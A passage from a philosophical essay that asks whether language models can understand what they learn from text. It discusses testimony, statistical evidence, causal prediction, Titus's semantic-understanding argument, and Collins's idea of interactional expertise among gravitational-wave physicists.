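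He also denies that abilities always need practice, and his example is a tip from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you touch your thumb and index finger together and press the muscle at the base of the thumb, it feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives the feel of medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. With this tip, you can test a steak on your first try. The tip does work without practice on steaks, but it relies on a sample the reader always has, his own hand, so it is not an example of words alone conveying an ability.

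### Telling and explaining

Grimm compares giving someone a whole corkscrew with giving them its parts in a box. Pessimists think knowledge is like the whole corkscrew, which the hearer merely accepts, and understanding is like the box of parts, which the hearer must assemble. If the parts need too much assembly, it is doubtful that you have given the person a corkscrew.

Grimm thinks this picture is wrong about both understanding and knowledge. He was once waiting at Paddington station when he heard an announcement that his train was late because a passenger had fallen ill. Everyone on the platform now understood why the train was late, and could rule out a strike or a broken signal. They didn't understand much, since the announcement left out how one passenger's illness holds up a train, but Grimm compares this with passing on a mild case of flu, which is still passing on flu. Hearers also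 need some background knowledge. The answer "Traffic" explains why a friend is late only to someone who knows about roads and cars. Grimm concludes that how easily hearers take up either understanding or knowledge depends on their background, and that neither is ever handed over whole.

Hazlett adds that pessimists rely on too simple a model of testimony, in which a speaker asserts something and a hearer believes it. People also explain things, using analogies, comparisons and questions from both speaker and hearer. He borrows an example in which someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert. Instead of answering yes or no, the father says that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. This helps the listener understand the daughter better than a yes or no would.

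Hazlett proposes three marks of a testimonial exchange to decide whether this still counts as testimony. The hearer would give up what she has learned if she stopped trusting the speaker. She may refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if what she learned turns out to be wrong. Hazlett argues that understanding gained from an explanation sometimes has all three marks.

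Understanding gained from another person's words sometimes bears the marks of testimony, but these fade as the understanding improves. A pupil who sees how a proof works no longer needs to refer doubters to his teacher, and he would keep his understanding even if the teacher turned out to be a fraud. Hazlett himself says that the marks are absent when one person persuades another with an argument. In empirical subjects, the hearer usually still depends on the speaker for some of the facts. A boy whose father tells him that a bad wire in the wall started a fire could come to see for himself how a hot wire sets wood alight, but he would still have only his father's word that there was a bad wire.

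Malfatti goes further than either of them and argues that a speaker can produce understanding that she does not have. Lilith, a science teacher, resembles Lackey's creationist Stella. She denies that people are warming the planet but teaches the accepted theory conscientiously. Malfatti separates understanding a theory from understanding the thing it is about. To understand a theory, a person must:

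- know which claims belong to it;
- know how those claims depend on one another;
- be able to reason with it;
- be able to apply it to make predictions;
- know what the world would be like if it were true;
- know by what mechanisms, according to the theory, the things we observe would come about.

Lilith meets all these conditions, none of which requires her to believe the theory. On a school trip she can point to a glacier and say what will become of it if emissions continue. But Malfatti denies that she understands climate change itself. Some philosophers would say this is because her beliefs about it are false, others because she has no good answer to the theory she rejects and no good reason to disregard the experts. Her students believe what she teaches, ask questions when it puzzles them, and come to understand both the theory and climate change itself. Malfatti claims only that testimony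 can produce understanding. She accepts that a speaker who understands something deeply can explain it well and still fail to get it across.

Part of the disagreement may arise because "transmission" covers several steps. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, reports that most authors think people can encourage understanding in others but not transmit it. She argues that understanding can be transmitted, that transmission has three stages, and that the features of each stage explain some of the conflicting intuitions.

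### What more could the father tell his son?

The father in Pritchard's example stops after one sentence, but he could continue. He could say that electricity warms a wire as it passes through, which is how the toaster works, and that a loose joint between two wires can get much hotter than the rest. He could then explain that there was a loose joint inside the wall, right against some dry wood, and that wood catches fire when it gets hot enough.

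Suppose the boy takes all this in. He can now explain the fire in his own words. He can work out that the loose joint would have done no harm if the electricity had been off that week. He may even see why his parents tell him not to run the heater's cable under the rug, where it can get crushed and the heat can't escape, although the explanation of the fire didn't mention rugs. He has the fourth and sixth abilities on Hills's list, at least for simple cases, and he gained them by listening to five sentences.

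His sister hears the same five sentences, trusts her father just as much, and can repeat them word for word, but she can't answer when someone asks her about the cable under the rug. If her father told her the answer, she would have a sixth sentence and still be stuck at the next new case. If he told her that the first five together explain the fire, she would believe him without seeing how, like a pupil who knows that certain statements prove a theorem but can't follow the proof. He could keep adding sentences, but none is certain to give her the understanding her brother got from the first five.

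Pessimists are right, then, that no list of sentences is enough for every hearer. Optimists can answer that this is also true of knowledge, since a child who didn't know what wiring was could not have learned even the cause of the fire. But to know the cause, the children only had to follow a sentence and trust the person who said it, whereas to understand the fire they had to use several sentences together on a question that none of those sentences answered. This is a modest form of pessimism, and it can be true even if all of the boy's new information came from his father.

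### Learners that depend on text

Both sides in this debate accept that people come to understand chemistry by reading chemistry books and working on what they read. Pessimists deny that being told is enough, but they accept that someone can start from what she was told and reach understanding through her own efforts. In her remark about good teachers, Zagzebski assumes that students do this. So pessimism does not refute the argument from testimony.

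Gomes and Shyam argued that a model's beliefs can be justified because it learned from texts that contain knowledge. A similar argument can't show that a model understands because it learned from texts by people who understood. Alice's textbook was written by someone who understood ammonia, but Alice still didn't understand it.

Optimism does not by itself show that a network can understand, either. Grimm holds that words convey understanding to a hearer with the right background, and he suggests that some of this background comes from experience or is inborn. A network begins its training with no background into which a sentence about wiring could fit, so if it learns only from text, that text has to supply the background too. Both views therefore give reason to examine what a learner can do with its material rather than where the material came from.

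Pessimists could still see several differences between a student and a model. Zagzebski requires the learner's own mind to do the work, and the student does it when she struggles with an exercise. A critic could say that pre-training is work done on the model, not by it. Reinforcement learning, which builds on the model's own attempts, looks more like the practice Hills has in mind. But the pessimists don't specify exactly what kind of work counts, because they were thinking of people.

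Hills's abilities are also weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. A child who explains a house fire in her own words has probably heard only one or two explanations of it. A model may have learned from thousands of variously worded explanations, some of which will have mentioned rugs. Morita suggests asking a student who has learned that the earth's rotation makes typhoons turn anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere whether the same is true of water running out of a bath. A student who understands the explanation can work out that the effect matters only on a very large scale. This is a good question for a student who has never met it, but it is a poor test of a model because many popular articles give the answer. Experimenters should still look for the fourth and sixth abilities, but they have to use cases that the training texts did not work through, and check that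 a model can apply an explanation as well as state it.

Finally, Hills says that a person who understands why p believes p. If language models have no beliefs, a model that could do everything on her list would still not understand by her definition. Malfatti's distinction weakens this objection. Like Lilith, such a model could understand the theory of climate change without believing it, and it might bring other people to understand the climate.

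## The argument that statistical knowing excludes understanding

A critic might accept that people learn chemistry from books and that a theorist can understand the orbit of Mars without owning a telescope. She could still object that a student reads a book for what it means, while a language model only learns which words tend to follow which. If she is right, it makes no difference how good the books are. Her argument has two premises:

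1. What a language model acquires from text, it acquires statistically.
2. What a learner acquires statistically cannot amount to understanding.
3. So what a language model acquires from text cannot amount to understanding.

"Statistically" can mean several things here. The critic may mean that the model's evidence is statistical, like a gambler's evidence about a horse. She may mean that the learning procedure is statistical, because it adjusts the network until its predictions fit the frequencies in the text. Or she may mean that the model ends up with only statistics.

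One of these claims can be true while another is false. A doctor who discovers from hospital records that a drug causes strokes has statistical evidence, but she learns about a cause. A clerk who memorises a table of average rainfall learns only statistics, though he does it by ordinary reading. An argument from one claim to another therefore needs an extra premise.

### Evidence that consists of odds

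The best-known examples of the weakness of statistical evidence come from law. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The probability that A didn't pay is 0.501. A civil court normally decides for the side that is more probably right, so the organisers should win, but Cohen thought this manifestly unjust. They could also sue the other 999 spectators on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admissions, although everyone agrees that 499 people had already paid.

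Cohen blamed the use of ordinary probability, in which the two sides' chances must add up to one. He proposed that courts instead compare how strong a case each side has made, so that one side's case can get stronger without the other's getting weaker.

Raising the probability of guilt doesn't remove the discomfort. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) discusses a version in which only ten of the thousand spectators bought tickets. The chance that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is now 0.99, but it still seems wrong to convict one of them, John, on that basis, even though it would seem fine to convict him on a videotape with the same chance of being misleading.

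They also give an example from outside the courts. You hold a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. Most people would say you don't know your ticket lost, even if it did. Now suppose your ticket had one chance in a thousand, and you have looked up the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there. Newspapers make mistakes, so suppose the chance that you won anyway is one in a million. Most people would say you now know you lost, though the probability that you lost is the same as before.

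Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explained the difference in terms of causes. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She couldn't see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would strengthen her case against Red Cab, because a red taxi would explain what he saw. Evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening would also help, because the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has neither kind of causal connection to the accident. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson thought that evidence with the right causal connection gives some guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct by luck.

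Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have believed it. But if you had only the odds, you would still have believed you had lost. Similarly, a court that relies on the numbers at the stadium would convict John even if he were one of the ten who paid.

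Neither explanation has settled the argument. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck found Thomson's main argument unconvincing. The legal scholar Michael Pardo thinks Safety is what matters in law (a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false), and Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Enoch and colleagues claimed only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, and not that knowledge always requires Sensitivity. They also said they would rather their children lived under courts that make fewer mistakes than under courts that convict only when they know.

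Neither account rules out evidence just because it is statistical. Enoch and colleagues point out that an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time also gives us statistical evidence. Thomson allows that statistics can have the right causal connection. If the racial composition of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both the difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

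Some of a language model's answers resemble the verdict against A. Suppose someone asks where a private citizen called Sigríður was born, and the model's answer is Iceland because most people with that name in its texts were Icelandic. Its answer would be the same if this Sigríður had been born in Canada. But when a model's answer is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it is more like your belief about the lottery after reading the newspaper. If the capital were Melbourne, people would have written that in the texts, and a model trained on them would probably give that answer too. The same training procedure produces both kinds of answer, so a statistical procedure does not always leave a learner with evidence like the odds at the rodeo.

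All these cases concern knowledge of individual facts, which is different from understanding. Someone who doesn't know whether her ticket lost can still understand how the lottery works and why nearly every ticket loses. Conversely, the boy whose father told him that faulty wiring burned down the house has a sensitive belief about the cause but doesn't understand it. To draw a conclusion about understanding from the rodeo case, a critic would have to show that understanding a subject depends on knowing particular facts about it, and that the model's only evidence for those facts is statistical.

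### Learning by prediction

A critic could instead argue that because pre-training rewards a network only for predicting the next token, the network would learn only which tokens are likely.

Cherkassky and Lee (2024) argue in *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* that people generalise using a small number of abstract concepts, while GPT-4's generalisation is "statistical in nature" and so depends on its training data and the wording of the question. They tested an early 2024 version by asking several questions about the same concept. GPT-4 correctly denied that a rational number and an irrational number can add up to a rational one. (A rational number can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers; an irrational number, such as √2, cannot.) When they asked for a rational and an irrational number whose product is rational, it gave a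 wrong example.

Cherkassky and Lee comment that no rational and irrational number have a rational product. There are infinitely many such pairs, because zero is rational and zero times any irrational number is zero. GPT-4 still failed the question, since it didn't think of zero either. But one mistake about a concept doesn't show that someone lacks it, since Cherkassky and Lee made this mistake and have the concept of a rational number. Other questions were fairer. For example, GPT-4 failed to see that a continuous function with the values 0 and 999 must take the value 699 somewhere in between. A student who made this mistake would also give us reason to doubt that she understood continuity, however she had learned mathematics. The fact that GPT-4 learned statistically therefore added nothing to the evidence from its wrong answers.

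People also learn statistically, from a very early age. Speech has few pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether babies can do this from the order of syllables alone. They played each baby two minutes of synthetic speech made from four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku". The words came in random order, with no word twice in a row, and no pauses or changes of stress marked where they ended.

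The only useful clue was the probability of one syllable given the one before it:

P(next syllable | this syllable) = number of times the pair occurs ÷ number of times this syllable occurs

Inside a word this probability was 1, since "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the other three words could come next. The babies then heard the invented words again, along with sequences that joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. They listened longer to the joined sequences, which psychologists take as a sign that these were less familiar. The babies had also heard those sequences during the two minutes, but less often, so they had learned something about how the syllables went together.

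The experiment shows that learning from frequencies can be part of how a creature comes to understand a language, since babies like these grow up to speak one. It doesn't show that statistical learning is enough for understanding, because the babies didn't understand "bidaku", which means nothing. A critic can reply that babies also see faces, reach for things and want to be fed, and that understanding comes from these. That may be right, but then a model would fail to understand because it lacked these other things, not because it learned statistically.

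### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

The third claim, that a model ends up with nothing but statistics, would if true be the strongest reason to deny that the model has explanatory understanding, because statistics can allow someone to predict an event without being able to explain it. For example, a storm often follows when a barometer's needle falls, but the falling needle doesn't explain the storm. The needle falls because air pressure drops, and the same weather that lowers the pressure brings the storm.

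Suppose a lighthouse keeper records the needle and the weather for 1,000 days. The needle falls on 200 of them, and a storm follows on 160 of those. It doesn't fall on the other 800, and a storm follows on only 40 of those. After seeing the needle fall, she should expect a storm with a probability of 160/200, or 0.8.

She then opens the case and pushes the needle down with her finger on 100 days chosen at random. Her finger has no effect on the air, so storms should be as common on these days as on days in general. There were 200 storms in 1,000 days, so she should expect about 20 in 100:

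- P(storm | she sees the needle fall) = 0.8
- P(storm | she pushes the needle down) = 0.2

The diary of the first 1,000 days doesn't contain the second number. In a world with different physics, where a falling needle causes storms, the keeper might write exactly the same diary, but pushing the needle down would bring a storm 80% of the time. So a reader who has only the diary can't tell which world it comes from. Days when the needle stuck and storms came anyway might give the reader a hint, but she would have to assume that whatever made it stick had nothing to do with the weather.

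Someone who knows only the frequencies can predict storms well, but she can't say why they come or what would happen if somebody interfered with the barometer. We expect a person who understands the weather to be able to say both. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make this charge against language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that people judge by causal models of the world, while language models rely on correlations and construct no causal model.

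But a model learns from texts, and unlike a diary of the weather, many texts report what happened when somebody interfered with something. Scientists describe experiments, mechanics describe repairs that made no difference, and textbooks say that barometers do not cause storms. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 passages in which someone notices a barometer's needle falling, and a storm follows in 800 of them. It also contains 50 passages in which someone pushes the needle down, and a storm follows in 10. A model that predicts both kinds of passage well must give a storm a probability of 0.8 after the first kind and 0.2 after the second. It has learned only from the frequencies of texts, but those frequencies reflect the difference between seeing the needle fall and pushing it down.

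This reply refutes the claim that a learner trained on text can learn only correlations between events. It doesn't show that any particular model has grasped the difference between seeing and pushing. A network could learn that storms are mentioned less often after the word "push" and still be unable to answer questions about other instruments. To test a model, we could ask whether holding a candle under a thermometer would warm the whole house, and then ask about an invented device that no text describes. The model's own explanations wouldn't settle the matter, since Alice could repeat what her chemistry textbook told her about ammonia without being able to use it.

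Texts also give a distorted picture of events. Novelists mention barometers mostly when a storm is coming, so storms may follow falling barometer readings more often in fiction than at sea. And if nobody has done the relevant experiment, there is no report to learn from. A person could do the experiment but a base model can't, although a model that learns to program by reinforcement learning can change a line of code and find out whether the program still works.

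Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their claim about correlations with experiments in which models did substantially worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This is evidence that the models relied on familiar text. But people also reason less well about unfamiliar causes, so answers no better than guesses would be stronger evidence that the models had no causal model at all.

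### Does meaning explain what a model does?

The most careful version of the argument from statistics is about semantic understanding. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, begins with the Functioning Criterion, which she thinks any system with such understanding must meet. It requires that we be able to explain causally how the system works by appeal to the meanings of its internal states, and that those meanings typically drive both how the states change and what the system does. For instance, if a woman picks up an umbrella after reading "rain", what the word means to her is part of the explanation.

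Titus doesn't offer this criterion as a full definition of semantic understanding, and she leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness. She allows that a computer could meet the criterion even if only physical or mathematical properties ever cause anything in it. The question is whether its behaviour is better explained by what its states mean or by something else, such as word frequencies.

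She then separates carrying information about meaning from using it. Word2Vec, a family of simple networks from 2013, learned to predict nearby words and in doing so gave each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. To complete the analogy "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what?", researchers calculated

x = vec(Cambodia) − vec(Switzerland) + vec(Swiss)

and looked for the word whose vector was closest to x. If it was "Cambodian", the answer was correct. One version got 55% of such questions right when they concerned meaning and 59% when they concerned grammar. Titus accepts that the vectors carry information about nationality, because they correlate with it. But she thinks that we can explain the answers entirely by where the words occur in text, without supposing that nationality plays any role in how the network works.

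Titus treats a more striking result the same way. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that three kinds of word vector produce the same mistake, and suggested that something similar may underlie human judgments of this sort. Titus answers that descriptions like Linda's occur more often near "feminist" than near "bank teller". A network could reproduce the mistake from that fact alone, without judging what feminists are like.

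Titus's general explanation is the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so there are strong correlations between where words occur and what they mean. A network that tracks only where words occur will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. In her phrase, its behaviour "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use". Both sides accept that these correlations exist. Titus argues that if they are enough to explain a model's behaviour, we should prefer that explanation because it is simpler.

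Titus considers three ways to resist the argument. One is to say that newer models do things that word frequencies can't explain, such as summarising an article. She replies that articles are full of cues, such as frequently repeated terms and phrases like "I will argue that", and that a model may have trained on similar summaries. She adds that many summaries were poor. When she asked ChatGPT to summarise part of a draft of her paper, it used a technical term that appeared nowhere in the paper. Her complaint about quality has little force now, because models have improved a lot since then, but her point about cues doesn't depend on the summaries being poor.

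Another reply to the argument is that a word's meaning is just its pattern of use in a language, so a system sensitive to the pattern is sensitive to the meaning. Titus objects that a person who knows that tables and chairs go together responds to tables and chairs, not only to the words. If semantic understanding were only sensitivity to words, we would be wrong about our own understanding, because we take ourselves to be talking about things. She thinks we should avoid this conclusion if we can.

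The reply she takes most seriously is that a network may become good at prediction by becoming sensitive to meaning. She agrees that researchers could test this with causal abstraction analysis. They first propose a simple account of how the network might do a task. For addition, the account might be that it adds the units, carries and then adds the tens. They then look for parts of the network that correspond to these steps, and change one of them to see whether the output changes as the account predicts.

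In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues did something like this with BERT, a language model from 2018, and found evidence that it reasoned about the relations between sentences. Titus was not persuaded. They had first trained BERT further on labelled sentences designed to teach it those relations, so their result didn't show what training on ordinary prediction produces. She also thinks such a test must compare an account based on meaning with one based on word frequencies, since the two will often predict the same outputs.

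She found no better evidence in ChatGPT's post-training. OpenAI had reported that InstructGPT, a closely related model, was about twice as truthful as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all the gain came from non-committal answers such as "I have no comment". She extended her argument to models that learn from pictures with captions, because the arrangement of colours in a picture of a cat is not a cat, just as the word "cat" is not. Her example was DALL-E 2, which failed in all ten attempts to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster.

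All the systems she examined date from 2023 or earlier, and she knew of no published analysis of this kind for GPT-3 or ChatGPT. She concedes that she hasn't shown that such models definitely lack semantic understanding, but concludes that we should assume they lack it until somebody produces better evidence. Her argument therefore depends on what experimenters find, and they have since looked inside many other models.

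The argument also depends on her claim that the Statistical Hypothesis is simpler, which is less clear than it looks. Suppose a model has to continue "4,817 + 2,956 =". The most likely continuation is 7,773. One network might produce it because it has memorised the sum, and another because it adds the digits and carries. Both give the right continuation a high probability, so we could call both sensitive to statistics, but that description doesn't distinguish between them. To count as a rival explanation, the Statistical Hypothesis would have to specify which statistics a model uses and how it computes them. A version that did this for a large model might no longer be simple, and the computation it described might include states that stand for things.

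Titus could answer that addition is a special case. Someone with no idea of quantity can add numerals correctly by following rules about their shapes, as Searle's man in the Chinese Room follows rules for Chinese characters. Sensitivity to what "feminist" means, by contrast, would require some sensitivity to the conditions under which a person is a feminist. That is a fair answer, but it moves the argument from statistics to grounding. The objection becomes that nothing connects the model's states to the world, rather than that the model learned from frequencies.

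### A walk through words

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than Titus from a more abstract description. They picture the tokens a model can produce as points, with arrows from each token to those that might follow it. The model draws each next token at random, weighted by its probabilities, and the resulting path is the answer. The model never checks whether a sentence is true, and the same process produces both true and false sentences. They conclude that we should normally expect invented facts from such a system, and that it produces true statements only when likely wording happens to match the facts or something outside the model constrains it.

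They then compare human judgment with a model's output in seven respects: grounding, how situations are parsed, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. In each, they find that people have something models lack. They don't expect larger models to close the gap, and they think search tools and external documents make a model more convincing without making it know more.

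The picture of a path also fits a person typing a letter. Given what she has written so far, each possible next word has some probability, and her letter is the path she takes. This description is accurate, but it leaves out how she chose her words, which is where her understanding would show. It also leaves out how a model arrives at its words. The probabilities on the arrows depend on all the preceding text, so the network has to compute them afresh for every token and can't read them off a chart. Whether it understands anything depends on that computation.

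Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity merely because we can describe its operations in simpler terms, such as calculating statistics or predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only cells firing. Such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system fitting the simpler description can't have the capacity. Millière and Buckner hold that a model's design, size, training task and data often don't settle this, and that we need experiments on what trained models do and how they work inside.

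Titus is less open to this charge because she compares two explanations of a model's behaviour and accepts that experiments could decide between them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more open to it when they argue from the path of tokens, but several of their seven contrasts don't depend on that argument. They claim, for instance, that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words never reflect an internal sign of uncertainty. Experimenters can test this by checking whether a model has an internal state that tracks how likely it is to be wrong, and whether changing that state changes what it writes. Other contrasts could be real without making a difference to explanatory understanding. For example, a student who doesn't care whether she is right about the tides may still be able to explain them.

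Some simple descriptions of a system do count against its understanding. If we learned that a machine looked up its answers in a list, as Block's imaginary machine does, we would have good reason to deny that it understood them. Saying that a system looks up the answer rules out other methods, such as working the answer out, but saying that it predicts the next token doesn't, because a system could predict the end of a calculation by doing the calculation.

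## Expertise as membership of a community of speakers

A critic could accept that a statistical learner might understand something and still object to the material that language models learn from. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied scientists since the 1970s, raises such an objection. He thinks a person can come to understand physics through language alone, without doing physics, but only by talking with physicists. He doesn't think reading what they publish is enough.

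### Talking physics without doing it

*Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) defines interactional expertise as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Contributory expertise is the ability to practise a specialism and add to it. A physicist who builds mirrors for a detector has contributory expertise in mirrors, but she also needs interactional expertise to work with colleagues whose jobs she can't do.

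Much of what she learns from those colleagues is tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. For example, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. Collins thinks that fluent conversation is full of such knowledge and that a newcomer can absorb it from the talk.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the underlying idea the separation principle. A community develops its understanding of the world by doing things and talking about them, but an individual member can acquire that understanding from the talk alone. She won't learn to ride a bicycle this way, but they claim she can learn to make technical judgments about a practice that are as good as a practitioner's. They think society depends on this ability. Managers run technical projects, referees assess research and coaches train athletes without being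 able to do all the work themselves.

Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean the kind that shows up in conversation or in answers to questions. They don't separate semantic from explanatory understanding, though a person would need a good deal of both to keep up with specialists.

Collins and Evans also describe interactional expertise as parasitic. If the physicists all stopped work and only people like Collins went on talking, the language of the field would probably become distorted or die out. They say this prediction still needs testing. But if they are right, a person's expertise can be both parasitic and genuine, so Collins needs some other reason to deny that a language model has interactional expertise.

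Collins's main example is himself. Gravitational waves are minute ripples in space, and physicists look for them with interferometers, which send laser light along two arms and compare the beams that come back. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) dates his contact with the field to 1972, when he was writing a PhD in sociology and physicists were arguing about whether Joe Weber had already detected the waves. He did eight interviews in Britain and America that year and then 14 more in Europe and America. In the mid-1990s he began spending much more time with the physicists, and within a few years he was joining in their technical conversations.

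In 2000 Collins argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build interferometers with arms four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, said that Barish needed to do more research on noise before building them. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, because the same noise would matter much less in arms a hundred times as long, and that only engineering remained.

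Collins later published this exchange with a note inviting readers to stop at that point and work out what he should say next. In the conversation, he asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large interferometers would need because they required more light. It had not, so he asked whether the new arrangement could have noise of its own. Barish said "Of course", but he called this technical noise, meaning that it would take hard work but was not a fundamental obstacle.

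Collins couldn't have built either machine, yet he found a gap in an expert's argument. Finding that gap is better evidence of understanding than repeating a definition, although part of his question may have come from the disaffected scientist. His expertise had limits. He later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and got into another argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

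### Passing for a physicist

In an imitation game, a judge compares the answers of someone who belongs to a group with those of someone who is pretending to. Alan Turing based his test for machines on a parlour game of this sort. Collins and his colleagues use imitation games to find out how much people can learn about a group by talking with its members.

Collins took the test himself in the mid-2000s. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he had been studying the physicists for more than 30 years when an expert set seven questions about gravitational waves. Collins and a specialist in the field both answered them. *Testing the Invisible College of Physics* (2006) reports that Collins gave both sets of answers to a panel of gravitational-wave researchers, who couldn't tell which was his.

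The conditions of the test helped him. Collins and Evans explain that questioners could not ask for mathematics, or for personal details such as who had supervised his PhD. The answers were also edited to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to consider only the substance. Most of these rules are fair, since a physicist's writing style is not part of her physics. The ban on mathematics is more serious because physicists express much of what they understand in equations. The test therefore covered only the part of the subject that people can discuss without equations.

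If any well-read outsider could have answered the seven questions, the judges' failure would be weak evidence that Collins's decades of conversation mattered. Collins's 2016 chapter describes a later test that allowed for this possibility. A physicist at Cardiff University set eight technical questions, which were answered by Collins, gravitational-wave physicists, other kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were much better than those of the other two groups.

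These results concern one unusually persistent man, but in 2004 Collins and Evans began testing groups, starting with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a note when they hear it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who see colours and talk about ripe tomatoes and clashing clothes. If talk is enough, they should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (2015) predicts more generally that where two groups deal with each other regularly, members of one should be able to describe the other's experience. Most people have no such regular contact with people who have perfect pitch, so they should find it harder to pretend to have it.

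Collins (2024) looks back on such experiments in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* and holds that someone immersed deeply enough in a group's language can be indistinguishable from a full member in an imitation game. Most of the experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, so they don't show what a particular colour-blind person can do. Passing means that he can talk about red things as other people do, not that he knows what red looks like. Collins's separation principle requires only that he can talk this way.

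Collins and Evans also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, a bolder claim that, in principle, no test using only language could distinguish someone with purely interactional expertise from a practitioner. They didn't really believe it, and when they tested people who had been blind from an early age in 2007, they expected to find where the hypothesis failed and were surprised when it didn't. They now think it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

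The hypothesis is hard to test properly. A person who fails may have had too little conversation, and one who passes may have learned partly by watching. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical immersion tend to understand a practice better. Collins and Evans answer that such people probably hear more of the talk too. In a reply to Ribeiro and Lima, Collins (2016) argued that research on physical closeness to a practice would be interesting but would not bear on the idea of interactional expertise. He seems to dismiss its relevance too quickly. Even if closeness doesn't matter to the definition, it matters to the evidence, because if seeing the apparatus taught Collins some of what he knew, he didn't learn it all through language.

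### The dispute with Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. He thought that understanding a practice requires skill in it, and that even the concept of a chair depends on having a body that can sit. Collins objected that, if that were true, nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at a high level.

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, but according to Sacks she spoke with complete fluency. Lenat concluded that a computer wouldn't need a human-like body to learn language either. Collins agreed about the body but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought they could not be socialised, that is, brought into the shared life and language of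 a group.

Collins's own argument starts from Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could speak. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a community of talking lions would have no concept quite like our "chair". But Collins thought that a lion cub with the capacity for conversation, if it grew up among people, would learn to recognise and discuss chairs from friends who sat on them. Bodies affect what a community talks about, but an individual with a different body can still take part in the conversation.

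Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a sense of front and back. This is a good reply to Lenat. Her case suggests that a person can manage with very little bodily ability, but it doesn't show that a learner can manage with none. Her case is also weak evidence, as Collins and Evans admit, because Sacks was not investigating this question.

Collins later gave up part of his position. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes and never learn to talk, so living among speakers can't be enough. He concluded that a learner also needs the right sort of brain, and that the human brain evolved along with the human body. Madeleine had such a brain despite her disabilities. He left open whether engineers could build something to do the same job.

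Collins has the stronger argument about particular skills. Being unable to play tennis doesn't by itself prevent a language model from understanding tennis, just as never having played doesn't prevent a coach from understanding it. But neither Collins's case nor Madeleine's shows whether a learner with no senses at all could understand the conversation, since both of them had senses.

### How physicists ignore a paper

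Collins's case against language models relies on what scientists learn from one another and do not publish. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this with a study from 2014. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which argued that the standard interferometers, in which light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it further.

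Collins asked them why. He combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field in a list of eight reasons:

- their training had directed their attention elsewhere;
- something about the style was wrong;
- they had never heard of the journal;
- they had never heard of the author;
- they had never come across this article or a similar one by him;
- he had achieved little in science;
- the journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people;
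- it was a typical attack on relativity, and such attacks were long out of date.

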